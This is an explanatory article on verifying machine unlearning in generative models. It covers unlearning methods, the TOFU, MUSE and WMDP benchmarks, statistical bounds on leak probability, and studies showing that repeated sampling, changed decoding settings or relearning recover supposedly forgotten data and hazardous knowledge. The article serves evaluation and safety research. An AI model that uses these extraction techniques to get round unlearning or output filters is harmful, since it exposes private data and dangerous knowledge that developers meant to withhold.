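# Verifying that a generative model has forgotten or no longer produces information

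## What is claimed when a model is said to have forgotten

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or knowledge. The term dates from 2015. Most of the early work addressed a problem in data protection law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand that companies delete their personal data, and a company may receive that demand after it has trained a model on the data. The models of that period mostly sorted inputs into a fixed set of classes. Now that models also generate text and images, researchers also try to remove copyrighted novels, artists' styles and knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon, and they call all of this unlearning.

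It is difficult to verify that a model has forgotten information. A generative model samples its outputs at random, so even a hundred answers that omit the information do not show that it is gone. The word "forgotten" also covers several claims, and evidence for one may provide no support for another.

### A model as a probability distribution

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. For a prompt x, the probability of an answer consisting of the tokens y₁ to yₘ is therefore a product:

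P(y₁, …, yₘ | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

A prompt gives rise to a probability distribution over all possible answers. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) argue that evaluators should judge that whole distribution instead of a single output. Nobody can write it out in full, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. An evaluator with access to the token probabilities can compute the probability of one exact wording, but the same secret can be worded in many ways. In practice, evaluators learn about the distribution by sampling from it.

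The decoding method is the rule for picking tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so in principle a prompt always gives the same answer. Evaluators like it because others can reproduce the result. Products mostly sample instead, to improve quality. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that decoding for maximum probability gave bland text that got stuck in loops. Sampling from the full distribution gave incoherent text, because there are tens of thousands of unlikely tokens and a real chance that one of them gets picked and derails a sentence.

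Two settings steer between these extremes. Temperature, T, rescales the model's raw scores u before they become probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

A temperature (T) below 1 sharpens the distribution towards the likely tokens, and a temperature above 1 flattens it. As T approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as "nucleus sampling", keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities.

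A hypothetical example shows how much these settings can change a model's answers even when its weights stay the same. A developer has trained a model to forget where a woman named Anna Weber lives. When asked for her address, the model assigns a probability of 0.90 to the token "I", which begins "I do not know". It assigns 0.04 to "14", which begins her true address, "14 Mill Lane", and 0.03 to each of two tokens that begin harmless answers. Suppose the rest of each answer then follows with certainty. Greedy decoding always returns "I do not know". Plain sampling at temperature 1 returns the address in 4 answers out of 100. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling, so the address appears about once in 500 answers. At temperature 1, a top-p threshold of 0.8 leaves only the first token, so the address never appears, while a threshold of 0.95 returns it in slightly over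 4% of answers.

A leak is an output that reveals the target information, as decided by a stated scoring rule. The leak probability is the chance that one sampled output to a given prompt is a leak. As the example shows, this probability depends on the model, the prompt and the decoding settings, so a figure given without the settings means little. The assumption that the rest of the address follows by itself is a simplification, but a reasonable one. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes the same mechanism in unlearned models, where the probabilities of the remaining tokens become sharply peaked once sampling has produced the first revealing one.

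Most image generators start from random noise and turn it, step by step, into a picture that fits the prompt. A seed, the number that initialises the random number generator, determines this noise. In principle, the same prompt, seed and settings give the same picture, and a new seed gives a different one. Image generators have no standard counterpart to greedy decoding that would give a tester the single most probable picture, so trying a prompt with one seed samples only one of the possible pictures.

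### Three claims

A developer who reports that a model has forgotten something may mean only that people who ask normal questions, at the settings the product runs with, do not get the information, or get it so rarely that the developer considers the rate acceptable. This is a statistical claim about typical prompts, and it does not cover deliberate attempts to extract the information.

A stronger claim is that even determined effort does not recover the information. This claim is vague until someone specifies who is trying and what access they have. A user with a chat window can rephrase the question, set up a role-play or ask ten thousand times. Someone with the model's weights can do far more, such as briefly training the model on related text to see whether the knowledge returns, which researchers call relearning.

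The remaining claim, about the model's history, is that the model is as if it had never been trained on the data. In the literature, the forget set is the data to forget, and the retain set is the data whose effect should stay. A retrained model, which some papers call the retain model, is a reference model trained without the forget set. The claim holds if nobody can tell the unlearned model from a retrained one. Because training is random, the formal definitions of unlearning compare distributions of models rather than two individual models.

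This last claim does not imply the others. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) points out that a retrained model may still answer questions about the forget set correctly, because it generalises from the remaining data. For example, a model that has learned what phone numbers look like can still produce a deleted one. Conversely, a filter can keep every trace of a text out of a product's answers while leaving the underlying model unchanged.

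### Removal and suppression

Removal means that the information, or the influence of the data, is no longer in the model. Suppression means that the information does not appear in outputs, whether or not the model still holds it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces much of the confusion about unlearning to people treating these goals as interchangeable.

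A training example has no location in a model's parameters, so it cannot be deleted like a row in a database. In practice, removing it means taking it out of the training data and training a new model, which is often prohibitively expensive for today's large models. Some procedures organise the original training so that a deletion requires redoing only part of it, but they cannot help with a model already trained without them. Most methods for generative models therefore aim to suppress information rather than remove it, and Bogen and colleagues remark that these methods are closer to alignment training (the tuning that steers a model towards wanted behaviour) than to unlearning.

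Suppression can require keeping the information. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman, so a developer who has removed the character from the image model may have to keep information about him elsewhere in the system. Because both removal and suppression should produce clean outputs, an evaluator cannot determine from those outputs alone which has taken place.

### Removing a data set's influence and removing a concept

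Even removal has two possible targets, which Triantafillou and colleagues name separately. Untraining removes the influence of particular examples, while unlearning, in their narrower sense, removes the whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent. Most of the literature still uses "unlearning" for both.

A training set of simple shapes illustrates the difference between untraining and concept unlearning. Suppose the forget set holds two circles and a star. A model retrained without those three items still handles circles, because the data contain plenty of others, but it fails on the star, because few other stars remain. This result counts as successful untraining but as a failure to remove the concept "circles and stars", for which the right reference is a model that never saw any circle or star. In symbols, let D be the training data, S the forget set and S_full the set of all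 examples of the concept in D. Untraining aims to match a model trained on D without S, and concept unlearning aims to match a model trained on D without S_full.

How much untraining changes depends on how far the model memorised the examples. One standard measure of memorisation for an example x is

mem(x) = Pr[a model trained with x predicts x correctly] − Pr[a model trained without x predicts x correctly]

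A photograph of a cat mislabelled "chair" has a high memorization score because a model would not call it a chair without having seen that label. A typical, correctly labelled cat photograph scores near zero because a model can learn to label it from other cat photographs. If a forget set contains only such typical examples, the original model is already close to one retrained without them. A developer could then return the original model unchanged and correctly say that it has been untrained in this sense, but the person asking for deletion is unlikely to have had that in mind.

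The distinction also determines which tests are relevant. Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given item was in a model's training data, so it suits a claim of untraining. A model can pass this test on every item in the forget set and still have the dangerous knowledge those items represented, having learned it from other documents. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that the existing labels "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning" do not replace this distinction, because it is unclear whether they describe the procedure's input or its result, and the cat example supports their argument.

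Those who define forgetting as making a model behave "as if it had never been trained on the data" acknowledge that the definition has limits. It may be impossible in practice to list every example of a concept. Developers who apply unlearning to someone else's pretrained language model often do not know what it was trained on, and their forget set may never have been part of the training data. For very general abilities, there may be no natural subset of the data to leave out. In such cases, there is no reference model to compare against.

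### What privacy, copyright and safety cases need

A privacy deletion request most naturally calls for the claim that the model is as if it had never been trained on the person's data. Bogen and colleagues note that suppressing outputs may not address a complaint that a company used the data without consent. But many people who ask for deletion worry about what strangers can find out. For them, the model must also not produce the information in ordinary use, and if strangers may go to some trouble, resistance to determined attempts to elicit it matters too. Retraining without the person's data does not guarantee this, because a model trained on similar people's records can combine them with an address and an age in the prompt to infer someone's state of health. It must also first be decided what counts as the person's data, and it is not obvious whether a family photograph belongs in the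 forget set when the person is only in the background.

Copyright cases depend largely on outputs. In United States law the question is whether an output is substantially similar to the protected expression in a work, so the claim about ordinary use matters most, and how much adversarial effort should count is a legal question. Bogen and colleagues reject a defence based on the never-trained claim, which holds that a novel did not cause a passage if a model trained without the novel produces the same passage. They point out that quotations, copies and derivative works usually remain in the training data. Their example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, which can still produce a recognisable Mickey Mouse, apparently because people had licensed their own holiday photographs from Disney World. Untraining is plausible for a verbatim passage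 but less so for a character, which is a concept.

For hazardous knowledge, the claim must be that even determined effort can't recover the information, because the users who matter are the ones who will try. The claim must also cover the whole concept, not just a list of documents, because much dangerous knowledge is latent in harmless text. For example, one can derive formulas for toxic molecules from a high school chemistry curriculum, and deleting high school chemistry would remove far more than anyone intends. Unlearning also can't control what users put in the prompt. A user who pastes in part of a recipe supplies missing knowledge, and the model can use its general ability to reason about chemistry to work out the remaining steps.

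### The common methods

Gradient ascent adjusts the model's weights to make the forget set less probable, the reverse of ordinary training, which makes the training text more probable. The objective doesn't specify when to stop, and the procedure can damage the model's other abilities. A common variant, gradient difference, therefore adds ordinary training on the retain set.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is related to gradient ascent but more restrained. It penalises the model for giving a forget-set answer a high probability compared with the original model. The loss is (2/β) · log(1 + (π/π₀)^β), where π is the answer's probability under the current weights, π₀ is its probability under the original weights, and β controls sharpness. As π/π₀ falls towards zero, so does the loss, and the pressure to lower the probability further fades, which does not happen with gradient ascent.

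Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes a model's activations on forget-set text towards a fixed random direction at a chosen layer, while keeping its activations on retain-set text close to their original values. This is intended to feed noise to later layers whenever the hazardous topic comes up.

Prompt-based methods do not change the model's weights. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes two. In-context unlearning places worked examples in the prompt, including a wrong answer to the question the model should fail. Soft prompting trains a small set of numerical vectors that accompany the user's text and steer the model away from the target. A plain written instruction from the developer in the system prompt is also a prompt-based method.

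Refusal training teaches the model to decline to answer. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer each forget-set question with one of a hundred versions of "I do not know the answer", and to answer retain-set questions normally. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) call methods with this goal heuristic unlearning, and distinguish them from methods that aim to match a retrained model exactly or statistically.

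An output filter is a separate program, often a trained classifier, that inspects each of the model's outputs and blocks those it recognises. An input filter does the same to prompts. Neither a filter nor a prompt-based method can support a claim that information has been removed from the model. Both also stop working when somebody runs the weights without the surrounding system, so they offer little protection for models whose developers publish the weights.

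### The benchmarks

Most experiments on language models use one of three test beds. TOFU, short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning, consists of 20 questions and answers about each of 200 authors invented by the language model GPT-4. Researchers first fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Since the authors do not exist, the model can only have learned about them from the fine-tuning. Producing a retrained model also takes little compute, because researchers only need to fine-tune the same base model on the remaining authors. They use questions about real authors and general facts to check whether unlearning has damaged the model's other knowledge. The setup is somewhat artificial, because the model learns the facts in a short, late round of training and not from scattered mentions across the web.

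MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-way Evaluation) uses two sets of real text, BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. It tests separately whether the model repeats passages word for word, whether it can answer questions about their content, and whether a membership test reveals that it was trained on them. Retrained models are also available for MUSE.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that stand in for hazardous knowledge, including 1,273 on biology. The group that built it also devised RMU. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) uses the terms of Triantafillou and colleagues to class WMDP as a test of removing a concept, and TOFU and the news part of MUSE as closer to untraining. It places the novels in between because they are memorised passages that together make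 up one fictional world. WMDP's questions target knowledge that a model picked up from an unknown number of documents during its original training, and the benchmark supplies no retrained model for comparison. Experiments on it can therefore test whether a model produces the knowledge in ordinary use or under determined efforts to extract it, but not whether the model is as if it had never seen the data.

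## What a finite number of clean samples can show

A tester who sends one prompt to an unlearned model 200 times and gets 200 clean answers has learned something about the leak probability p, though less than one might expect from 200 samples. If the samples are independent draws at fixed settings, the tester can use elementary probability to calculate how much.

### The chance of missing a leak

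If a single output leaks with probability p, it is clean with probability 1 − p. All of k independent outputs are clean with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a prompt has a 0.001 probability of producing a leak each time it is sampled, a tester who draws 100 samples will see no leak about 90% of the time. With 1,000 samples, the tester will still see none about 37% of the time, and it takes about 3,000 samples to bring that figure down to 5%. Even if the model passes such a test, a million queries with the same prompt after release would produce about 1,000 leaks on average.

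### From clean samples to an upper bound

In practice the tester does not know p. The tester knows that n samples contained no leak and wants to know how large p could be. A standard answer is the largest p that would still produce n clean samples 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all n samples of a prompt are clean, the 95% upper bound on its leak probability is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The bound is about 1.5% for the 200 samples per prompt that Reisizadeh and colleagues drew, and 0.29% for the 1,024 that Scholten and colleagues drew in most of their experiments. To rule out a leak probability above one in a million at the same confidence level, a tester needs about three million clean samples of the same prompt.

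The 95% means that if many testers followed this procedure, at least 95% of them would get a bound above the true p. It does not mean that a particular model has a 95% chance of being safe.

When some samples do leak, the Clopper-Pearson bound, which dates from 1934, extends the same reasoning. For S leaks in n samples, it is the value of p at which S or fewer leaks would occur with probability α, where α is the accepted chance of error. Statistical software computes it as

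p_max = B(1 − α; S + 1, n − S)

where B(q; a, b) is the q-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters a and b. With S = 0 and α = 0.05 it reduces to the earlier formula. Two leaks in 200 samples give an observed rate of 1% and a 95% upper bound of about 3.1%. Scholten and colleagues set α at 0.01, so their bounds hold with 99% confidence and are somewhat higher: 1,024 clean samples then give 0.45%.

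A high upper bound does not necessarily mean that the model leaks, because a small sample can also produce one. A tester who stops after 20 clean samples gets an upper bound of 14%. Evidence of leakage has to come from observed leaks or from the matching lower bound, which is about 0.18% for two leaks in 200 samples and zero if there are no leaks, whatever the sample size. With 1,024 samples, a 99% upper bound above 10% does indicate a leaky model, since it takes around 80 leaks to produce one. Readers can only tell these cases apart if the tester reports the number of leaks (S) and the number of samples (n) with the bound.

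### Bounds for graded scores

Many scoring rules do not give a yes or a no. ROUGE-L, for example, measures how much of a reference answer's wording reappears in the output in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 1. For such scores Scholten and colleagues use the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which limits how far the observed distribution of scores can stray from the true one. For any threshold x, with confidence 1 − α,

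Pr(score > x) ≤ (share of samples scoring above x) + √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

The second term is a safety margin that the tester must add even if every sample scores zero, so the bound cannot fall below it. At n = 1,024, the margin is about 3.8% for 95% confidence and 4.7% for 99%.

| Clean samples (n) | 95% upper bound on p, yes/no scores | Lowest possible 95% DKW bound | Leaks per million queries at the yes/no bound |
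|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 27% | 139,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 12% | 29,500 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 8.7% | 14,900 |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 3.8% | 2,900 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1.2% | 300 |

The DKW bound is looser because it holds for every threshold at once. It also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so reaching 0.29% would take about 175,000 clean samples. A tester who needs only one threshold can fix it before the test, count every score above it as a leak, and use the Clopper-Pearson bound instead.

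### The most revealing of k answers

These bounds concern a single output. A user who keeps asking can pick out the most revealing of several answers, and leak@k measures what that user gets. If S₁ to S_k are the scores of k independent outputs to one prompt, then

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

where E denotes the expected value. With yes/no scores this is 1 − (1 − p)^k again. With graded scores it is no longer a probability: a leak@k of 0.5 may mean that the best answer always reveals half of the reference text, or that it reveals all of it half the time.

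The obvious way to estimate leak@k is to draw k samples and take the highest score. The result is right on average but noisy. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead draw a larger number n of samples and, in effect, average the highest score over every possible group of k among them. Suppose the scores are yes or no and c of the n samples leak. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n. Of the C(n, k) possible groups, C(n − c, k) contain no leak, so the share of groups with at least one leak is

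1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated tests is exactly leak@k. Any group of k taken from n independent samples is a set of k independent samples, so it is clean with probability (1 − p)^k. Averaging over groups keeps the same expected value but removes the variation that comes from picking one group at random. Substituting the observed rate c/n for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k is simpler, but it gives an estimate that is too low on average.

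For graded scores, sort the samples from lowest to highest, s₁ to sₙ. The sample in position j is the highest in C(j − 1, k − 1) of the groups, which gives

estimated leak@k = Σⱼ sⱼ · C(j − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k), summed from j = k to n

If five samples score 0, 0, 0, 0.4 and 1, and k is 2, there are ten possible pairs. Four include the sample that scored 1, three others have a highest score of 0.4, and three contain only zeros. The estimate is (4 × 1 + 3 × 0.4 + 3 × 0) / 10 = 0.52. A tester who had drawn only two samples would have reported 0, 0.4 or 1.

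The leak@k estimate is stable when averaged over a benchmark. Reisizadeh and colleagues repeated one evaluation on TOFU's 400 forget-set questions 25 times, with 200 samples per question, and found a standard deviation of 0.001 at k = 1 and 0.007 at k = 128. For a single prompt, the estimate can be very unstable when k is close to n. In 200 samples, a single leak raises the estimated leak@128 from zero to 64%. Even 200 clean samples are compatible with a per-sample leak probability p of 1.5%, which gives a true leak@128 of 85%. In general, n clean samples give a 95% upper bound on leak@k of 1 − 0.05^(k/n), so an estimate of zero for one prompt is weak evidence that the true value is low unless n is many times larger than k.

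Reisizadeh and colleagues also describe how leakage grows with the number of samples, k, by fitting the curve L_k = 1 − (1 − L₁) · k^(−γ), where L_k is the estimated leak@k and a larger γ means faster growth. For a single prompt with a fixed p, the chance of staying clean falls exponentially with k. The average over many prompts falls more slowly because the prompts most likely to leak tend to do so early, and those still clean are less likely to leak on each further sample. The fit covers k up to 128 and may not hold at 10,000 samples.

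### Untested prompts and changed settings

Each of these figures applies only to the prompt that was sampled. Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that their framework analyses fixed inputs. A reworded question has its own leak probability, and even a million clean answers to the original wording do not bound that probability.

Using many prompts creates a different problem, because the samples come in clusters. Suppose a tester picks 200 prompts at random from a large pool, draws 50 answers to each and finds all 10,000 clean. With n = 10,000, the formula gives a bound of 0.03%. But the formula assumes independent draws, and further answers to the same prompt add little information about the prompts the tester did not pick. If 1% of the prompts in the pool leak every time and the rest never do, the average leak rate is 1%, more than thirty times the bound, yet a random choice of 200 prompts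 misses all the leaking ones 13% of the time. Counting only one answer per prompt gives n = 200 and a safe bound of 1.5%. Even this bound applies only to users whose questions resemble a random draw from the pool, so it does not cover attackers.

If a tester computes a 95% upper bound for each of 400 prompts, up to 20 of them can be expected to lie below the true value. To be 95% confident in all 400 together, the tester can divide the 5% error allowance by 400, which raises the bound for a prompt with 1,024 clean samples from 0.29% to 0.87%.

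A bound also applies only to the decoding settings of the test. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) took 10,000 emails from the training data of Pythia 2.8B, an openly available language model, and calculated how likely the model was to continue each one correctly. When only the 40 most probable tokens were allowed at each step, about 9,000 of the continuations had a probability of exactly zero. Top-p at 0.9 gave nearly the same number. Under plain sampling at temperature 1, no continuation had a probability of zero, although most of those 9,000 remained extremely unlikely. The zeros therefore came from the decoding rule. Scholten and colleagues sampled with top-p at 0.9, so their bounds do not cover a user who can set it to 1.

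### When the judge makes mistakes

Scholten and colleagues' proofs assume a "perfect oracle" that decides whether a text leaks, but real judges can miss leaks or report false ones. For questions about Harry Potter, the same researchers counted an answer as a leak if it contained a given keyword, which misses correct descriptions that don't use the keyword. Reisizadeh and colleagues give an example of a false leak. A TOFU question asks for the genre of the invented author Carmen Montenegro, which is historical fiction. A model answered with a nearly identical sentence that named fantasy instead. The answer scored 0.8 out of 1 on ROUGE-L because most of the words matched. It scored zero with both a language model acting as judge and an entailment model, which checks whether one statement implies another.

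Missed leaks weaken an upper bound in a way that is easy to calculate. Let d be the share of real leaks that the judge detects, and suppose for now that it never raises a false alarm. It then flags an output with probability d · p. Samples without a flag put a bound on d · p, so the tester has to divide by d:

p_max = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / d

Suppose the judge flags nothing in 1,024 samples, and that in an earlier trial it detected 45 out of 50 known leaks. If its detection rate d is 90%, the upper bound on the leak rate rises from 0.29% to 0.32%. But because the trial had only 50 cases, the Clopper-Pearson 95% lower bound on d is 80%. Using 80% raises the bound on the leak rate to 0.37%, or 3,700 possible leaks per million queries instead of 2,900. The combined confidence also drops to 90%, because either of the two 95% bounds may be wrong.

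That correction is modest, and it assumes that the 50 known leaks resemble those the unlearned model would produce. If the model now leaks in a way the judge never detects, such as by answering in another language, then d is zero for those leaks and no number of clean samples can bound their rate.

False alarms most distort measures based on the worst of many answers. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, a model that never leaks will still get a leak@128 of about 72%, since the chance of at least one flag in 128 outputs is 1 − 0.99^128 ≈ 0.72. If the model leaks at rate p and the judge flags a fraction d of leaks and a fraction f of harmless outputs, the observed rate of flags is d · p + f · (1 − p). A tester who knows d and f can then solve for p, which equals (observed rate − f) / (d − f). But when p is much smaller than f, a small error in f can be larger than p, so someone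 has to read the flagged outputs.

### The exact probability of a passage

A tester who can see a model's token probabilities can calculate the probability that it produces a fixed text without drawing any samples. Hayes and colleagues take a passage from the training data and use its first 50 tokens as the prompt and the next 50 as the target. They run the whole passage through the model once to get a probability distribution for each position given the tokens before it. They then apply the decoding settings to each distribution, read off the probability of each target token, and multiply the 50 values. The product is the probability that one sample reproduces the target word for word, and it takes no more computation even when it is as small as one in a trillion.

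With this probability p, the formula for k samples gives the number that an attacker needs in order to obtain the passage at least once with a chosen probability P:

k ≥ ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p)

Hayes and colleagues call the resulting measure probabilistic discoverable extraction. They leave the choice of k and P to the user, since a rate tolerable for a stock phrase may not be tolerable for a person's phone number. Repeated attempts matter most for information such as card numbers, because an attacker can check each guess elsewhere. They also checked the calculation by drawing 1,000 samples for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed frequencies matched the computed ones.

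The method also exposes passages that greedy decoding misses. For one passage, Pythia 12B gave the true token the highest probability at 49 of the 50 positions and the second highest at the other, where greedy decoding took the wrong token and diverged from the text. Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens reproduced the passage 16.2% of the time, so an attacker would need about six attempts on average. In another case, greedy decoding placed a Japanese handball player at the 1984 Olympics instead of the 1988 Games, while sampling gave the article's exact text 9% of the time. Across the 10,000 emails, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% from Pythia 2.8B, and the highest rate with repeated sampling was 9.04%.

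With enough samples, a model might produce a passage by chance without having memorised it. Hayes and colleagues tested for this using 10,000 emails from a spam collection outside the training data. With 500,000 samples per email and P set at 90%, they could extract 0.3% of these unseen emails and 4.4% of the training emails. Chance therefore explains few of the extractions from the training data, but this comparison is necessary whenever someone presents a very rare output as proof that a model still holds a text.

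The calculation requires the secret's exact wording and either the model's weights or an interface that returns probabilities for text the user supplies. Since the same secret can be worded in many ways, the result is only a lower bound on the leak probability, and a low value does not rule out a leak. Adding up the probabilities of the alternative wordings quickly becomes impossible. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 1.6 million ways to replace one token in a 50-token passage, and more than a trillion ways to replace two. For near matches, Hayes and colleagues return to drawing samples and counting.

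*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends the same approach to language models that fill in the tokens of a text over several steps instead of writing from left to right. The tester multiplies together the probabilities of recovering each token at the step where the model fills it in.

### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Other methods estimate the probability of an event without waiting for it to occur at its natural rate. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a related problem in which only the input is random, because their models decode greedily and give each input one fixed output. They estimated how often an input from a specified distribution makes the model output a particular token, for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model 65,536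 times, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these events even once. Wu and Hilton obtained the true values separately from about 4.3 billion random inputs.

Their more successful approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes the rare output more common, then weights each hit by the input's original probability divided by its probability under the altered distribution. An input with a probability of one in ten million under the original distribution and one in a hundred under the altered one counts as one hundred-thousandth of a hit each time it triggers the output. Wu and Hilton build the altered distribution from the model's gradients, which indicate the tokens that push it towards the rare output. In effect the method searches for failures, and if it finds none, its estimate is zero however common they are.

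Wu and Hilton's alternative estimates the probability of a failure without having to find one. It records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region that would produce the target token. The best version splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines the parts from different inputs, which turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. This works only to the extent that the two parts are independent. The method beat ordinary sampling but did worse than importance sampling. They still see a use for it where searching for a failure is hopeless. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, for example, nobody could find an input with a given hash, but treating the outputs as random would still give an estimate of that hash's probability.

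Both approaches need the weights and a formal description of the inputs. Wu and Hilton tested them on models with one, two and four layers, using single-token outputs and inputs whose tokens were independent. This setting is very different from a conversation in which a chatbot reveals someone's address. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) keeps the same setting and range of probabilities and adds a method that searches among internal activations instead of texts.

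*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to the tester's situation, since it estimates the probability of a rare output for a given prompt. Weighted ensemble methods run many partial generations side by side, copy those that seem to be heading towards the rare event and remove some of the others. They adjust the weights of the generations to keep the total probability correct. The user must supply a measure of progress towards the event, which this paper takes from the model's internal layers. Depending on the layer and settings, one set of estimates ranged from about 5 to 13 in 100,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 30,000 clean samples to bound p at 10 in 100,000.

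A developer may be more concerned with the worst of the many prompts that users will send. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small set of test prompts to the much larger number sent in deployment. They first estimate the probability p that each test prompt produces a leak, or another behaviour of interest, and convert it into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory implies that, under fairly general conditions, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ is approximately linear in ψ when ψ is high. They fit a line to the ten highest-scoring test prompts and extend it to higher scores.

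Suppose that among 1,000 test prompts, one in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. Going from 100 prompts to 1,000 then shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. The line implies that another tenfold rise would shrink it by a third again, to 2.67, so the worst of 10,000 prompts should leak about 0.2% of the time. For 100,000 prompts, the exponent is 1.78 and the forecast is 1.7%, although no prompt in the test came near that rate.

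Developers can then calculate the chance of at least one leak when each prompt gets one answer as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This is the formula for k samples, but with a different p for each prompt. Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single prompt has a high p.

They tested the method on Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models and their base models, with prompts seeking instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). In 34% of cases the forecast was too low, which would falsely reassure a developer.

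Most of these tests used the exact probability of one specified answer, which requires access to token probabilities. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller trial using only sampled answers, which any chatbot user could in principle collect, but it took at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts. The forecasts depend heavily on which ten prompts happen to score highest, and the largest extrapolation the researchers could check was a factor of 1,000. The method also assumes that test prompts and real ones come from the same distribution. This may hold if the test prompts are past queries and the real ones come from ordinary users, but not if an attacker adjusts each prompt in response to the model's last answer.

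## Experiments that sample unlearned language models many times

Until 2024, researchers tested unlearned language models mostly with greedy decoding, which gives one fixed answer per question. Several groups have since sampled between five and 1,024 answers per question and found that, with most unlearning methods, some sampled answers were correct where the greedy answer was wrong. Some of these correct answers come from information the model retained but the greedy test missed, while others are guesses, since a model that never saw the data will also answer correctly given enough attempts.

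### The Harry Potter and TOFU tests

Scholten and colleagues began this line of work by testing a version of Llama 2 that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Under greedy decoding, its answers seemed to contain no information about the books. When the researchers sampled answers instead, the 99% upper bound on the leak probability exceeded 10% for 38% of the questions.

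The paper does not give the sample size for this result. If the researchers used their default of 1,024, each question with a bound above 10% leaked about 80 times or more. The result would stand even with fewer samples. A question with no leaks gets a 99% bound above 10% only if it is sampled 43 times or fewer, and with so few samples every question's bound would have exceeded 10%. Since 62% of them did not, the researchers must have drawn at least 44 samples per question, assuming they drew the same number for each. The remaining 38% must then have leaked at least once.

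Scholten and colleagues also claim that simple sampling "breaks all state-of-the-art unlearning algorithms" and retrieves "most if not all" of the information. Their results support a weaker claim. The Harry Potter test covers one model and one unlearning method, and most of its questions stayed below the 10% mark. But that mark is lenient, since a question with a 5% chance of leaking per attempt will almost certainly leak within a hundred attempts.

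The researchers tested several methods on TOFU with Phi-1.5, a small language model, and scored the answers with ROUGE-L. On average, sampled answers were no closer to the reference than greedy ones. The greedy score and sampled average were 0.22 and 0.21 for NPO, 0.32 and 0.31 for gradient ascent, and 0.70 and 0.60 for RMU, which caused almost no forgetting. However, when the researchers plotted the scores of 1,024 sampled answers to one TOFU question, they found that methods with the same greedy score could have very different distributions. They therefore proposed a summary score for use during development, the average plus two standard deviations.

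The answer that put Carmen Montenegro in the wrong genre scored 0.8 on ROUGE-L, so a wide spread of scores does not by itself show that the model leaked information. Someone has to check what the high-scoring answers mean to know whether they were leaks.

### Leakage as the number of samples grows

Reisizadeh and colleagues measured what a user gets by asking repeatedly. They used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for TOFU, where the model had to forget 20 of the 200 invented authors, Llama-2-7B for the news part of MUSE, and Zephyr-7B-beta for the biology part of WMDP. They drew 200 answers per prompt at various combinations of temperature and top-p, and estimated leak@k for k from 1 to 128. The 80,000 answers for TOFU took ten minutes to generate and another thirty to score, so computing time is not a good reason to rely on greedy decoding.

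The scoring rule depended on the form of the reference answers. TOFU's answers are full sentences in which only a few words matter, so the researchers used an entailment model to check whether each output implied the reference. Using GPT-4o-mini as a second judge gave similar results. MUSE's answers are short keywords, so they measured the share of the reference's words that appeared in the output. For WMDP, they recorded the multiple-choice answer and also used the language model o3-mini to grade free-form answers on a scale from 1 to 3.

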